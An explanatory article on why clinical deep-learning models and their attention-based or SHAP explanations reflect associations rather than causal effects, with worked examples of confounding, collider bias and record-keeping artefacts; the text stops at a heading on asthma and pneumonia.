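# Association and Causation in Clinical Deep-Learning Models, and Causal Discovery from Health Records

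## What do clinical prediction models learn, and what would make it causal?

A clinical prediction model uses existing health records to estimate how likely a patient is to have a future event, such as a stroke within three years or death during a hospital stay. Many newer ones are deep-learning models, which are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, called weights, that developers fit to the records of hundreds of thousands of patients or more. Doctors who see a prediction often want a reason for it, and the software may supply one as a ranking of influential variables or as a chain of arrows from one clinical event to the next. The network has learned which events tend to occur together, so these arrows don't establish cause and effect, even though they look as if they do. This matters most to a doctor who wants to know what to change. Causal discovery is a separate group of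 methods designed to infer cause-and-effect diagrams from the same kind of data.

### Health records as sequences

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, measurements, orders and treatments, along with demographic and billing details. Staff enter this information for care and billing, not for research. Because the entries are dated, a program can arrange them in a sequence, such as a clinic visit, a high blood sugar result, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a prescription, and another blood test three months later. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) did this for 118 million patients. They converted 115 billion medical events into tokens (short codes, one or several per event) and trained a family of models called Comet on them. The sequence can also contain much less information. In *Learning the natural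 history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained their model Delphi-2M on sequences that listed each diagnosis once, at the age when it first appeared, along with sex, body mass, smoking, alcohol and death. Their training data came from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort.

Such a sequence reflects a patient's care as much as their disease. A test result exists because somebody ordered the test, and doctors order more tests for sicker people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those whom anaesthetists had graded as having life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those graded healthy.

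Models learn these record-keeping patterns along with medical ones. UK Biobank has hospital data for only some people and periods, and 93% of its septicaemia diagnoses come from hospitals. So Delphi-2M predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital entry as for people without one. Some of this difference may reflect real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think some associations of this kind are artefacts of how the data were assembled.

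### What a sequence model does with a record

A recurrent network processes events one at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the events so far, and predicts from the latest summary. A transformer, the design behind Comet, Delphi-2M and today's chatbots, computes a list of numbers for every event, called its representation. Each representation can draw directly on those of other events.

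Models that predict an outcome and models that predict the next event are trained the same way. The model outputs a probability for the outcome, or for each possible next event. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real event more probable, repeating this across the dataset. The procedure does not distinguish events that cause the next one from events that merely tend to come before it, since both improve the prediction. In *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, a review of the field, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on care logs can confuse the biology of a disease with the behaviour of clinicians.

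Transformers combine events through a calculation called attention. In the standard form, which *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) sets out, the network computes three vectors for each position in the sequence: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It scores position $j$ for use at position $i$ by multiplying query and key, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

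$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{D})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $D$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the attention weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much event $j$ contributes to the new representation of event $i$. A model performs many such calculations in parallel in each of its successive layers. Delphi-2M, a small model, performs 12 in each of its 12 layers.

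The sums above run only over positions up to $i$. Engineers call this restriction a causal mask, and attention that uses it "causal attention". The name has misled people outside the field. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains in a footnote that "causal" refers here to a built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones. An entry from March can contribute to the representation of an entry from April, but not the reverse. This would hold even if every pattern in the data were a coincidence. Delphi-2M's mask is stricter than most because it also excludes events recorded at the same time, but Shmatko and colleagues still caution against reading the model's learned dependencies as causal relationships that someone could use to change a patient's future health.

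### Association and causal effect

Two variables are associated when knowing one changes the probability of the other, whatever the reason. $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ holds. A causal effect concerns $P(Y\mid do(X))$, the probability of $Y$ if someone intervened to set $X$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to distinguish the two.

An association and a causal effect can point in opposite directions. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, retells a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Overall, success was associated with percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), a less invasive procedure that succeeded in 82.6% of 350 patients, while open surgery succeeded in 78.0% of another 350. Yet open surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and among patients with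 large stones (73.0% against 68.8%). The reversal arose because doctors tended to use PCNL for small stones, which are easier to clear. Of the 350 PCNL patients, 270 had small stones, compared with 87 of the 350 who had open surgery.

Suppose stone size was the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. If we weight the two size groups by their share of all 700 patients, we estimate that open surgery for everyone would have cleared about 83% of cases and PCNL for everyone about 78%. The observed $P(\text{success}\mid \text{PCNL})$ is 82.6%, while $P(\text{success}\mid do(\text{PCNL}))$ is roughly 78%. A model trained on these patients without their stone sizes would correctly predict a higher chance of success for those who had received PCNL, but its predictions would mislead a surgeon who used them to choose the operation.

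Treatments in ordinary health records are not assigned at random. If they were, the two quantities would agree. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves that under randomisation a variable has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. The proof also requires that the outcome seen under a treatment is the one the treatment would produce if assigned, and that every treatment being compared has some chance of being assigned.

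### Causal graphs

A causal graph represents such a situation with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. If no path along the arrows leads back to its start, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. For the kidney stones, arrows run from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success, and from treatment to success. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *do* operation fixes a variable at a value and deletes every arrow that points into it. Applying it to treatment deletes the arrow from stone size, which is the same arrow that randomisation removes in the real world.

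*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) stresses that drawing a DAG requires investigators to state, by leaving out arrows, which variables they believe do *not* cause which others, and that the data alone cannot prove these assumptions.

A third variable can stand in several relations to an exposure and an outcome:

- A **confounder** causes both. Stone size affects which treatment a patient gets and whether it works.
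- A **mediator** lies on the way from one to the other. Exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so cholesterol mediates part of the effect.
- A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Severe diabetes and an inflamed gallbladder can each put a person in hospital, so hospital admission is a collider between them.

The distinction matters because analysts routinely "control for" third variables, which is technically called conditioning. They may compare only patients with the same value of a variable, restrict the study to one value, or include the variable in a model alongside the others. Whether this helps depends on the graph. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, followed in either direction. Association passes along open paths but not blocked ones. Pearl's d-separation rules determine which paths are open, and *Methods in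 causal inference. Part 4* states them for the basic shapes. A path through a confounder or a mediator is open until the analyst conditions on that variable, whereas a path through a collider is blocked until the analyst conditions on the collider or one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent in the data.

Conditioning on a variable can therefore have three different effects. Conditioning on stone size removes a bias. Conditioning on cholesterol hides part of the benefit of exercise. Conditioning on hospitalisation, by studying only inpatients, creates an association where there was none. An inpatient with a healthy gallbladder must be there for some other reason, often severe diabetes, so gallbladder disease appears to be associated with milder diabetes. Glymour describes a real case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic.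 Severely ill people and healthcare workers were both more likely to get tested, so among people who were tested, working in health care seemed to protect against severe disease.

A deep-learning model conditions on all its inputs at once, and nobody has sorted them into confounders, mediators and colliders. Patients are in the dataset because they sought care, and seeking care is often a collider.

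### Three claims that one arrow can make

For example, Shmatko and colleagues asked which of one participant's past entries had raised Delphi-2M's predicted rate of pancreatic cancer. They used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which measures each input's share in a prediction by recomputing the prediction with parts of the record left out. A series of digestive-tract diagnoses had raised the predicted risk 19-fold. Someone might draw this as an arrow from digestive disease to pancreatic cancer, and the arrow could mean any of the following.

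1. **The association claim.** In the data, people with these digestive diagnoses receive a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer more often than people without them.
2. **The model claim.** Changing or deleting these diagnoses in the input changes the model's output. An explanation that gets this right is model-faithful.
3. **The causal claim.** Preventing or curing the digestive disease would change the patient's chance of pancreatic cancer.

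SHAP is evidence for the model claim, and the model's accuracy for people outside its training data is evidence for the association claim. Neither gives much reason to believe the causal claim. For instance, the digestive complaints may have been early signs of an undiagnosed tumour, in which case treating them would not have removed the tumour. The model's learned influences were also often symmetrical, with one disease raising the predicted rate of another about as much as the reverse, which is natural for an association but would be odd for a causal effect.

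Raskutti and colleagues formally define all three kinds of relevance and construct cases where they differ. Suppose a record holds a patient's weight twice, in kilograms and in pounds. One model might average the two entries, and another might use only the kilograms. Their predictions are identical on real patients, but deleting the pounds changes only the averaging model's output, so two model-faithful explanations of the same predictions will differ. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had argued earlier, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, that users of an attribution method have to choose whether it reports relevance to the model or relevance in the data, and that the right choice depends on the application.

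An explanation can also give no weight to a real cause. If exercise protected the heart only by changing cholesterol, adding exercise as an input would not improve the predictions of a model that already had the cholesterol level. A faithful explanation of that model could score exercise at zero, even though a patient who took up exercise would benefit.

The association claim is enough for ranking patients by risk, provided the association still holds where the model is used. Bashir and colleagues give the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because they are a sign of smoking. A dentist can use them to decide whom to recall first without needing to know why they predict it. Delphi-2M ranks patients reasonably well. Given two people of the same sex and similar age, one of whom goes on to get a particular diagnosis, it assigns that person the higher rate about 76% of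 the time, averaged over diagnoses. The model claim is useful for checking a model for faults, such as the reliance on hospital data sources described above.

Choosing a treatment requires the causal claim. Giving up smoking might help the gums, but bleaching the fingertips would not. Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, point out that even a system with perfect performance would recommend treatments based on past correlations. Sperrin, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Causal interpretation of clinical prediction models*, describe users who nonetheless alter a model's inputs to show what an intervention would supposedly achieve, which tests only the model claim.

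Reading a model's predictions as the effects of treatment could be dangerous in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026), a systematic review, found 64 studies that reported explanations of their models. Among other predictors, these explanations often highlighted exposure to vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give vasopressors to patients who are already very ill, so a high dose can be a strong sign that a patient may die. The predicted risk may well fall if someone enters a lower dose into the model, even though reducing the patient's actual dose could kill them.

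## What do attention weights and influence chains measure?

Some clinical models explain a prediction with a diagram of arrows between variables as well as a ranking. Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, describe one such neural network, CoI, which predicts kidney failure and death in intensive care. For each patient, it can draw a graph whose nodes are feature-and-time pairs, such as haemoglobin at the fifth visit. Arrows run from earlier nodes to later ones and finally to the prediction, and a path along them is an influence chain. In Li and Padman's formula, an arrow's thickness is the product of two importance scores and one attention weight, none of which measures the effect of one variable on another.

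### From RETAIN to Chain-of-Influence

CoI borrows much of its design from *RETAIN*, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed to be as accurate as other recurrent networks but easier to interpret. They tested it on heart failure prediction with data from Sutter Health, an American health system, covering 263,683 patients and 14 million visits. Two recurrent networks read a patient's visits from the latest back to the earliest. One produces a weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit $j$, and the other produces a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the numbers representing that visit. The model adds up the scaled visits and applies one layer of output weights $W$ to get a logit, a score on the log-odds scale that it converts into a probability.

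This last stage is simple enough to split the logit into a share for each medical code $k$ at each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W\big(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code appears at that visit, $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the code, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The shares add up to the logit, apart from a constant, as long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed. But both depend on the whole record, so deleting a code would also change the weights on everything else, and the logit would not generally change by exactly that code's share.

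Models in RETAIN's style are still in use, although the reliability of attention weights as explanations is debated, according to a review, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*. RETAIN draws no arrows between codes, and Li and Padman aimed to add them. *No Black Box Anymore* (Li, Yao and Padman, 2025) tested an earlier model from the same group on 1,422 kidney patients. That model also scored how features influence each other over time. The paper's abstract offered clinicians "transparent insights into disease progression mechanisms", which goes well beyond prediction because mechanisms are causal.

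### How CoI computes an arrow

CoI first compresses all of a visit's features into a short list of numbers (16 in the version that worked best on the kidney data). Two recurrent networks then compute a weight $\alpha_t$ for each visit and a vector $\beta_t$, much as in RETAIN. The model scales each visit's list by $\beta_t$ and passes the scaled lists through a stack of transformer layers, which use attention to combine information across visits. It then multiplies each visit's result by $\alpha_t$, averages over the visits and feeds the average to a small output network.

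Li and Padman build the arrows from three quantities. The first is a local contribution score for feature $i$ at visit $t$, where $X[t,i]$ is the feature's value:

$$C[t,i]=\alpha_t\sum_k \beta_t[k]\,W_{emb}[k,i]\,X[t,i]$$

This resembles RETAIN's share but lacks the output weights $W$. It also omits the transformer layers and the output network, which come between these numbers and the prediction. $C$ therefore measures how strongly a value enters the network, scaled by the weight of its visit, but not what the network does with it afterwards. One of the 16 numbers might raise the predicted risk and another might lower it, but the sum does not account for this difference, so a positive $C$ need not mean a higher risk.

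The second quantity, $A[t,t']$, is the attention weight between two visits, averaged over every layer and every parallel attention calculation, which gives one number for each ordered pair of visits. Each position in the transformer represents a whole visit, with its features already combined, so an attention weight can link the sixth visit to the fifth but not to the fifth visit's haemoglobin specifically. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), which tests explanation methods on engine sensor data, notes that attention over time steps likewise "cannot pick a sensor, only a time".

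The third quantity is the arrow itself, from feature $i$ at visit $t$ to feature $j$ at a later visit $t'$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{(t,i)\to(t',j)}=A[t,t']\;C[t,i]\;C[t',j]$$

An invented patient has one visit in January and another in April, and the attention weight between the visits is 0.5. The contribution scores are in brackets, and each cell is the product of its row's score, its column's score and the attention weight.

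| January feature | April kidney function (0.6) | April haemoglobin (0.1) | April outpatient claims (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (0.8) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Haemoglobin (0.4) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Outpatient claims (0.2) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table is a rank-one matrix. January haemoglobin has exactly half the "influence" of January kidney function on everything in April, and January claims have a quarter.

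CoI's formula has no parameter for the effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$. Failing kidneys cause anaemia, which lowers haemoglobin, and an insurance claim does not, so a table of real effects on haemoglobin would have a substantial number for kidney function and a zero for claims. The formula can produce that zero only by setting a whole score or the shared weight to zero. If January claims scored zero, they would have no arrows to anything, including April claims. With the 38 features in the kidney data, 1,444 arrows run between any two visits, and the formula computes all of them from 77 numbers (38 scores at each end and one weight).

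The same property affects the graph that a clinician would see. The full graph is too dense to read, so Li and Padman keep the three most influential features at the last visit, then the three strongest predecessors of each at the visit before, and so on backwards. If the arrows into one node are proportional to the arrows into another, both nodes have the same three strongest predecessors, which are the features with the largest scores at the earlier visit. The drawing then holds little more information than a list of the top three features at each visit, with arrows from every feature on one list to every feature on the next.

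In one example, Li and Padman follow stage 5 kidney disease, the most advanced stage, through the last three visits and describe a self-reinforcing chain in which each occurrence amplifies later disease. A simpler explanation is that the label tends to stay in the record once it appears, because stage 5 is effectively irreversible, as they note. Any feature that scores highly at three visits in a row will get thick arrows between those visits, unless the attention weights are small.

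### Which way the arrows point

The arrows run forward in time because the formula is applied only to pairs in which $t$ comes before $t'$, but the network itself processes the visits in both directions. Its recurrent parts are bidirectional, and Li and Padman describe no causal mask on the transformer layers, so the score of a January value can depend on what happened in April. This doesn't harm the prediction, since all the visits come before the outcome, but it makes "January influenced April" a poor description of the calculation.

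Li and Padman define $A[t,t']$ as the dependency from $t'$ to $t$, but then use it as the weight on an arrow from $t$ to $t'$. Under their definition, the weight on an arrow from January to April measures information passing from April back to January. The mismatch may be only a slip in the notation.

A causal mask would at least keep later entries out of earlier representations. Yadav and Subbian (2025) added one to their model of circulatory failure for this reason in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*. They still found that explanation methods that remove or shuffle inputs often gave scores that reflected later observations.

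### The cohorts and the deletion test

Li and Padman evaluated CoI on two groups of patients. One was 1,422 people with chronic kidney disease who had eight visits over two years, of whom 86 (6.0%) progressed to end-stage disease. The other was 65,366 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database, of whom 10.8% died in hospital. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random one who did not. CoI scored 0.960 on the kidney data and 0.950 on the intensive-care data, compared with 0.955 and 0.948 for a more ordinary transformer. The kidney difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty, and the held-out fifth of that cohort would have contained only about 17 people who progressed. So the accuracy results give little reason to think that CoI found structure in the disease that the ordinary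 transformer missed.

The choice of inputs also limits what a chain could show. Li and Padman motivate CoI with an example from intensive care, in which a drop in blood pressure leads doctors to give a vasopressor, which then affects heart rate and organ function. But their 15 intensive-care variables are age, sex, seven vital signs and six laboratory tests. Without the drug, this chain could never appear, and an arrow from blood pressure to later heart rate might partly reflect the missing treatment. Adding the drug would introduce confounding by indication, the bias that arises because the condition that prompts a treatment also affects the outcome. More than 92% of the values for each laboratory test were also missing. Li and Padman filled these gaps with statistical estimates, so many arrows from a laboratory value would start from an estimate.

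Li and Padman ran a deletion test to check whether the importance scores matched the model's behaviour. They ranked each patient's visits by $\alpha_t$, masked all the features at one visit, and recorded how far the logit moved in either direction. In the kidney model, masking a high-attention visit moved the logit by 0.42 on average, a middle-attention visit by 0.17 and a low-attention visit by 0.08. For a patient with a predicted risk of 6%, an upward move of 0.42 would raise the risk to about 9%. Masking three visits instead of one moved the logit by 0.89, 0.36 and 0.18, respectively. They also ranked features by their total $C$ over time. Masking the top feature moved the kidney logit by 0.51, compared with 0.11 for a low-ranked one. The order was the same throughout in the intensive-care model.

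This is decent evidence for the model claim. CoI's output depends more on the visits and features it scores highly, and to that extent the scores are model-faithful. But the result for visits is partly built into the architecture, because the network multiplies each visit's representation by $\alpha_t$ before averaging.

The test also doesn't assess the arrows, because Li and Padman ranked visits by $\alpha$ and features by $C$ but did not rank or delete anything by $\mathcal{I}$. A test of an arrow would have to interrupt the connection between two nodes while leaving the nodes in place. *CVTA* (2026), which describes another model for irregular time series, comes closer. In response to Jain and Wallace's argument that attention weights may not reflect what drives a model's predictions, it sets the weights on the three most attended variables to zero, rescales the others and leaves the inputs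 unchanged. Prediction error rose substantially and consistently. A similar test on CoI could show whether information passing between two visits matters to the output. It still couldn't separate one pair of features from another, because CoI has one weight for all of them.

No deletion test can establish the causal claim, because masking a visit changes only the model's input, not the patient. Li and Padman accept that the chains are "powerful statistical associations, not formal causal pathways", and suggest that future work could integrate causal discovery methods. That would take more than relabeling the existing arrows, because the formula has no term for the effect of one feature on another. Models with a built-in causal graph are designed differently from the start.

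Developers of other clinical models have given similar warnings. *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, which covers rehabilitation nursing for rare diseases, says that its attention patterns show model focus "rather than definitive causal importance". Reviewers in the study found that the attention maps sometimes emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason.

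### Faithfulness varies with the model

CoI's deletion results may not hold for attention in other networks. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compared several explanation methods on intensive-care records. They replaced the top-ranked readings with the same patient's nearest reading of the same variable, which keeps the input realistic, and measured how much the prediction changed. In one transformer, attention scored 0.053 and a random ranking scored 0.002. After the same design was pretrained, attention scored only 0.019. In another architecture, STraTS, attention scored 0.016 and a random ranking scored 0.007. Attention did better than chance in all four networks where they could test it, though sometimes only slightly.

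Clinical plausibility is a poor substitute for such a test. Li and Padman report that CoI's patterns agree with feedback from the kidney specialists they worked with, but so would many explanations that had little to do with the network's calculations. Yeo and colleagues, whose system uses a language model to put explanations into words, point out that a model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any source.

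Smoothness over time can mislead in the same way. In a study of circulatory failure, Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods to two patients' records. For many of the methods, the maps changed sharply between time steps five minutes apart, even though the patient was in circulatory failure throughout. They recommended methods that learn a mask over the inputs and can penalise abrupt changes. But Yeo and colleagues found that Dynamask, a method of that type, did worse on faithfulness than the gradient-based method Integrated Gradients on all five networks. The tasks and models differed, so the two studies don't strictly conflict. Still, a method that penalises abrupt changes will tend to produce smooth maps whether or not the model's behaviour is smooth.

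### A thousand versions of one model

Neural networks start training from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks that predict about equally well. To examine how this affects attention, Yadav and Subbian (*When Attention Fails*, 2025) trained 1,000 variants of one attention-based LSTM (a common type of recurrent network), each from a different random start, to predict death and classify patients by severity. Attention scores for individual patients differed significantly across the variants, and on visual inspection the variants did not consistently focus on the same feature-and-time pairs. Yadav and Subbian concluded that attention is an unreliable interpretability tool for clinical decisions with this kind of data.

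The study is strong evidence about consistency but weaker evidence about faithfulness. Two networks may rely on different copies of the same information, as with the weights in kilograms and pounds. Their attention maps will then differ, though each may still correctly describe its own network. Checking this would require a deletion test on each variant, because the maps alone can't show whether they are faithful.

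The inconsistency still undermines reading the maps as facts about disease. The causes of a patient's deterioration don't change when the model is retrained, so if the map changes with the random start, at least part of it must come from the training run. Li and Padman trained CoI from five random starts and averaged the accuracy, but they report no comparison of the chains from the five runs, so a clinician shown one chain would not know whether another run would have produced it.

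### Explanations compared with a known answer

Nobody knows all the true causes of illness in real patients, so a model's explanations can't be fully checked against them. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, therefore simulated 100,000 people from birth to age 16, using statistics from a Danish cohort. Each person had yearly counts of three kinds of childhood adversity, labelled Loss, SES (socioeconomic) and Dynamic (family dynamics). The researchers wrote 12 rules that decided who became ill. One rule required a loss in the first two years of life, and others depended on repetition, timing or order. The researchers then trained six types of model, four of them deep-learning models, and explained the predictions with SHAP.

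The deep-learning models often predicted almost perfectly, and for simple rules SHAP identified the right mechanism. Under one rule, earlier losses counted for more, and the SHAP plots for the whole population showed this clearly. SHAP became less reliable as the rules became more complex. Under one of the hardest rules, a person became ill if a Dynamic event came before the first Loss event, unless SES events occurred. A network called InceptionTime scored 99.98% on this rule, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes and is 100% for perfect prediction. Yet for one person who became ill, Coupland and colleagues found that SHAP gave all the person's Dynamic events negative values in this network, as if they had lowered the risk, even though the first of them was a necessary part of the cause. None of the six models' explanations correctly identified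 that event's role.

The simulation was much simpler than real health records, because the illness depended only on variables given to the models and the test data contained no errors. Unmeasured confounding therefore can't account for the misleading explanations. A likelier cause is their format, since SHAP gives each event a number and adds the numbers up, while a rule about order concerns how two events are related. The detailed comparisons cover only a few simulated people, and the study tested SHAP rather than attention weights or influence chains. It does show that a model can be almost perfectly accurate while a popular method of explaining it gets the direction of a cause wrong.

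### Explanations for auditing a model

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be causal to be useful. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, treat interpretability as a way to audit models before a hospital deploys them. Spending on physician and outpatient services, for example, ranks among CoI's most important features for kidney failure. Spending probably doesn't cause kidney failure, but a hospital with different prices or billing habits would want to know that the model relies on it.

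Fan and colleagues also found that attention can yield faithful explanations. They tested six explanation methods on three MIMIC-IV prediction tasks with three types of model. The most faithful method weights each attention map by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that attention. It applied only to the models with attention, which gave six combinations of model and task. It beat random highlighting in all six and Integrated Gradients in four, and ran about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Two popular alternatives, LIME and DeepLIFT, each lost to random highlighting in three of nine combinations. CoI's matrix $A$ is a plain average without gradients, so this result isn't evidence that its arrows are faithful.

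Although the instability that Yadav and Subbian found matters less here, because an auditor examines the particular network a hospital plans to use, it still needs reporting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist that would require researchers to publish at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability with any explanation of this type. A hospital that retrains its model would also have to repeat the audit, since the new network may depend on different inputs even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

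## Why can an accurate model be wrong about what a treatment does?

A model can predict well for new patients, and an explanation can report correctly what the model depends on, yet a doctor who uses them to judge a treatment can still get the direction of its effect wrong. This follows from what training rewards. Take a group of patients whose records look identical to the model, and suppose that a share $p$ of them die. If the model gives each of them a risk of $q$, its average penalty under log loss, a standard training target for such models, is

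$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. Training therefore pulls the model towards $P(Y\mid X)$, the death rate among past patients with the inputs $X$. Any input that separates patients with different death rates lowers the penalty, whether or not it is a cause of death. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals doesn't reveal whether it is, because the same doctors treated them in the same way and the association holds for them too.

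### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with some disease, 400 severe cases and 600 mild ones. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, with these (invented) results:

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 | 96 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Mild | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All | 380 | 99 (26.1%) | 620 | 86 (13.9%) |

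In both groups, treated patients died less often than untreated ones. Overall, though, treated patients died almost twice as often, because doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already more likely to die (confounding by indication).

The overall death rate in each column is an average of the rates for severe and mild cases, weighted by how common each is in that column. With $T$ for treatment, $S$ for severity and $Y$ for death:

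$$P(Y\mid T=t)=\sum_s P(Y\mid T=t,S=s)\,P(S=s\mid T=t)$$

Severe cases make up 84.2% of the treated patients, so the overall rate among the treated is 0.842 × 30% + 0.158 × 5% = 26.1%. Severe cases make up only 12.9% of the untreated patients, so the overall rate among the untreated is 0.129 × 40% + 0.871 × 10% = 13.9%.

Now suppose the hospital gave the drug to everyone. This wouldn't change how ill the patients were beforehand, so the weights would be those of the whole hospital, 40% and 60%. And if severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who dies, the 320 severe patients who got it are comparable to the 80 who didn't, so the 30% death rate should apply to all 400. The same reasoning holds for the mild cases. Making these two substitutions gives the adjustment formula:

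$$P(Y\mid do(T=t))=\sum_s P(Y\mid T=t,S=s)\,P(S=s)$$

The death rate would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% if everyone took the drug and 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22% if nobody did, so giving it to everyone would prevent 70 deaths per 1,000 patients. The other formula differs only in its weights, but it makes the drug look harmful.

More data would not correct the first comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates between treated and untreated patients runs from about 7 to 17 percentage points with 1,000 patients, and from 12.0 to 12.3 with a million patients in the same proportions. The interval narrows around 12.2, but the treatment actually *reduces* the death rate by 7 points. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that developers should train medical AI on far more records of what happened to treated patients, from both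 observational databases and randomised experiments. Among the general-purpose medical models it surveyed, only those trained solely on health records had such data. The argument is reasonable, but adding more observational records of this kind would not remove the confounding.

A model that had each patient's severity as an input could learn all four death rates in the table and get the drug's effect right. Real records usually capture severity only in part. Suppose this hospital's records flagged a random half of the severe cases and grouped the rest with the mild ones. Adjusting for the flag would give death rates of 24.5% with the drug and 17.7% without it, so the drug would still look harmful.

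Something similar probably explains an odd result from PREDICT, a set of equations for five-year cardiovascular risk developed from the primary care data of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) used it to predict a risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure. When they changed only the medication entry, to show that she took none, the predicted risk fell to 8%. They don't think she should stop taking the medication. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, were probably both the reason for the prescription and a cause of later heart disease.

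### Early signs, test times and late inputs

Apart from confounding by indication, a model can learn a dependence that isn't an effect because the outcome causes the predictor. A diabetes code carries the date of diagnosis, but the disease may have begun years earlier and damaged the kidneys in the meantime. A record may therefore list kidney disease before diabetes. A model would correctly learn that patients with kidney disease are more likely to be diagnosed with diabetes later, even when the diabetes caused the kidney disease.

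Health records also reflect how hospitals work. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and tried to predict from 272 types of laboratory test who would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), simply having an order on record was significantly associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. An order was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

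Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same type. The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Among patients with a *normal* white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 91.4% of those whose count was abnormally high at 4 p.m. and 93.0% of those whose count was abnormally low at that hour. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a test reflects how worried the doctor was.

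Moving a blood test to the afternoon clearly would not save a life, but a variable that sounds biological is easier to mistake for a cause. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

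The Boston data are two decades old, and Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time. Their percentages therefore don't carry over to a modern network with hundreds of inputs, but the problem remains. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a recent transformer-based system and reports the same bias in its laboratory data. The system fills in missing results before making a prediction, yet some information about which tests doctors had ordered still reaches the predictor.

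Inputs that are consequences of a treatment or habit cause a different problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used the records of more than 17 million British adults to model deaths from the disease. In the model, current smokers had a lower death rate than non-smokers when the other inputs were equal. The researchers warned against interpreting this as causal, but van Geloven and colleagues recount that policy-makers initially took smoking to be protective, and that France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

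The likely explanation is that the inputs included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers who have the same lung disease leaves out the harm that smoking does by causing that disease. It can also introduce collider bias, because a non-smoker with lung disease is more likely than a smoker to have another cause for it, such as a genetic predisposition, which may itself raise the risk of dying. Recording all the inputs on the same day doesn't prevent this, because a current smoker has usually smoked for years and the effects are already in the record.

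### Asthma and pneumonia

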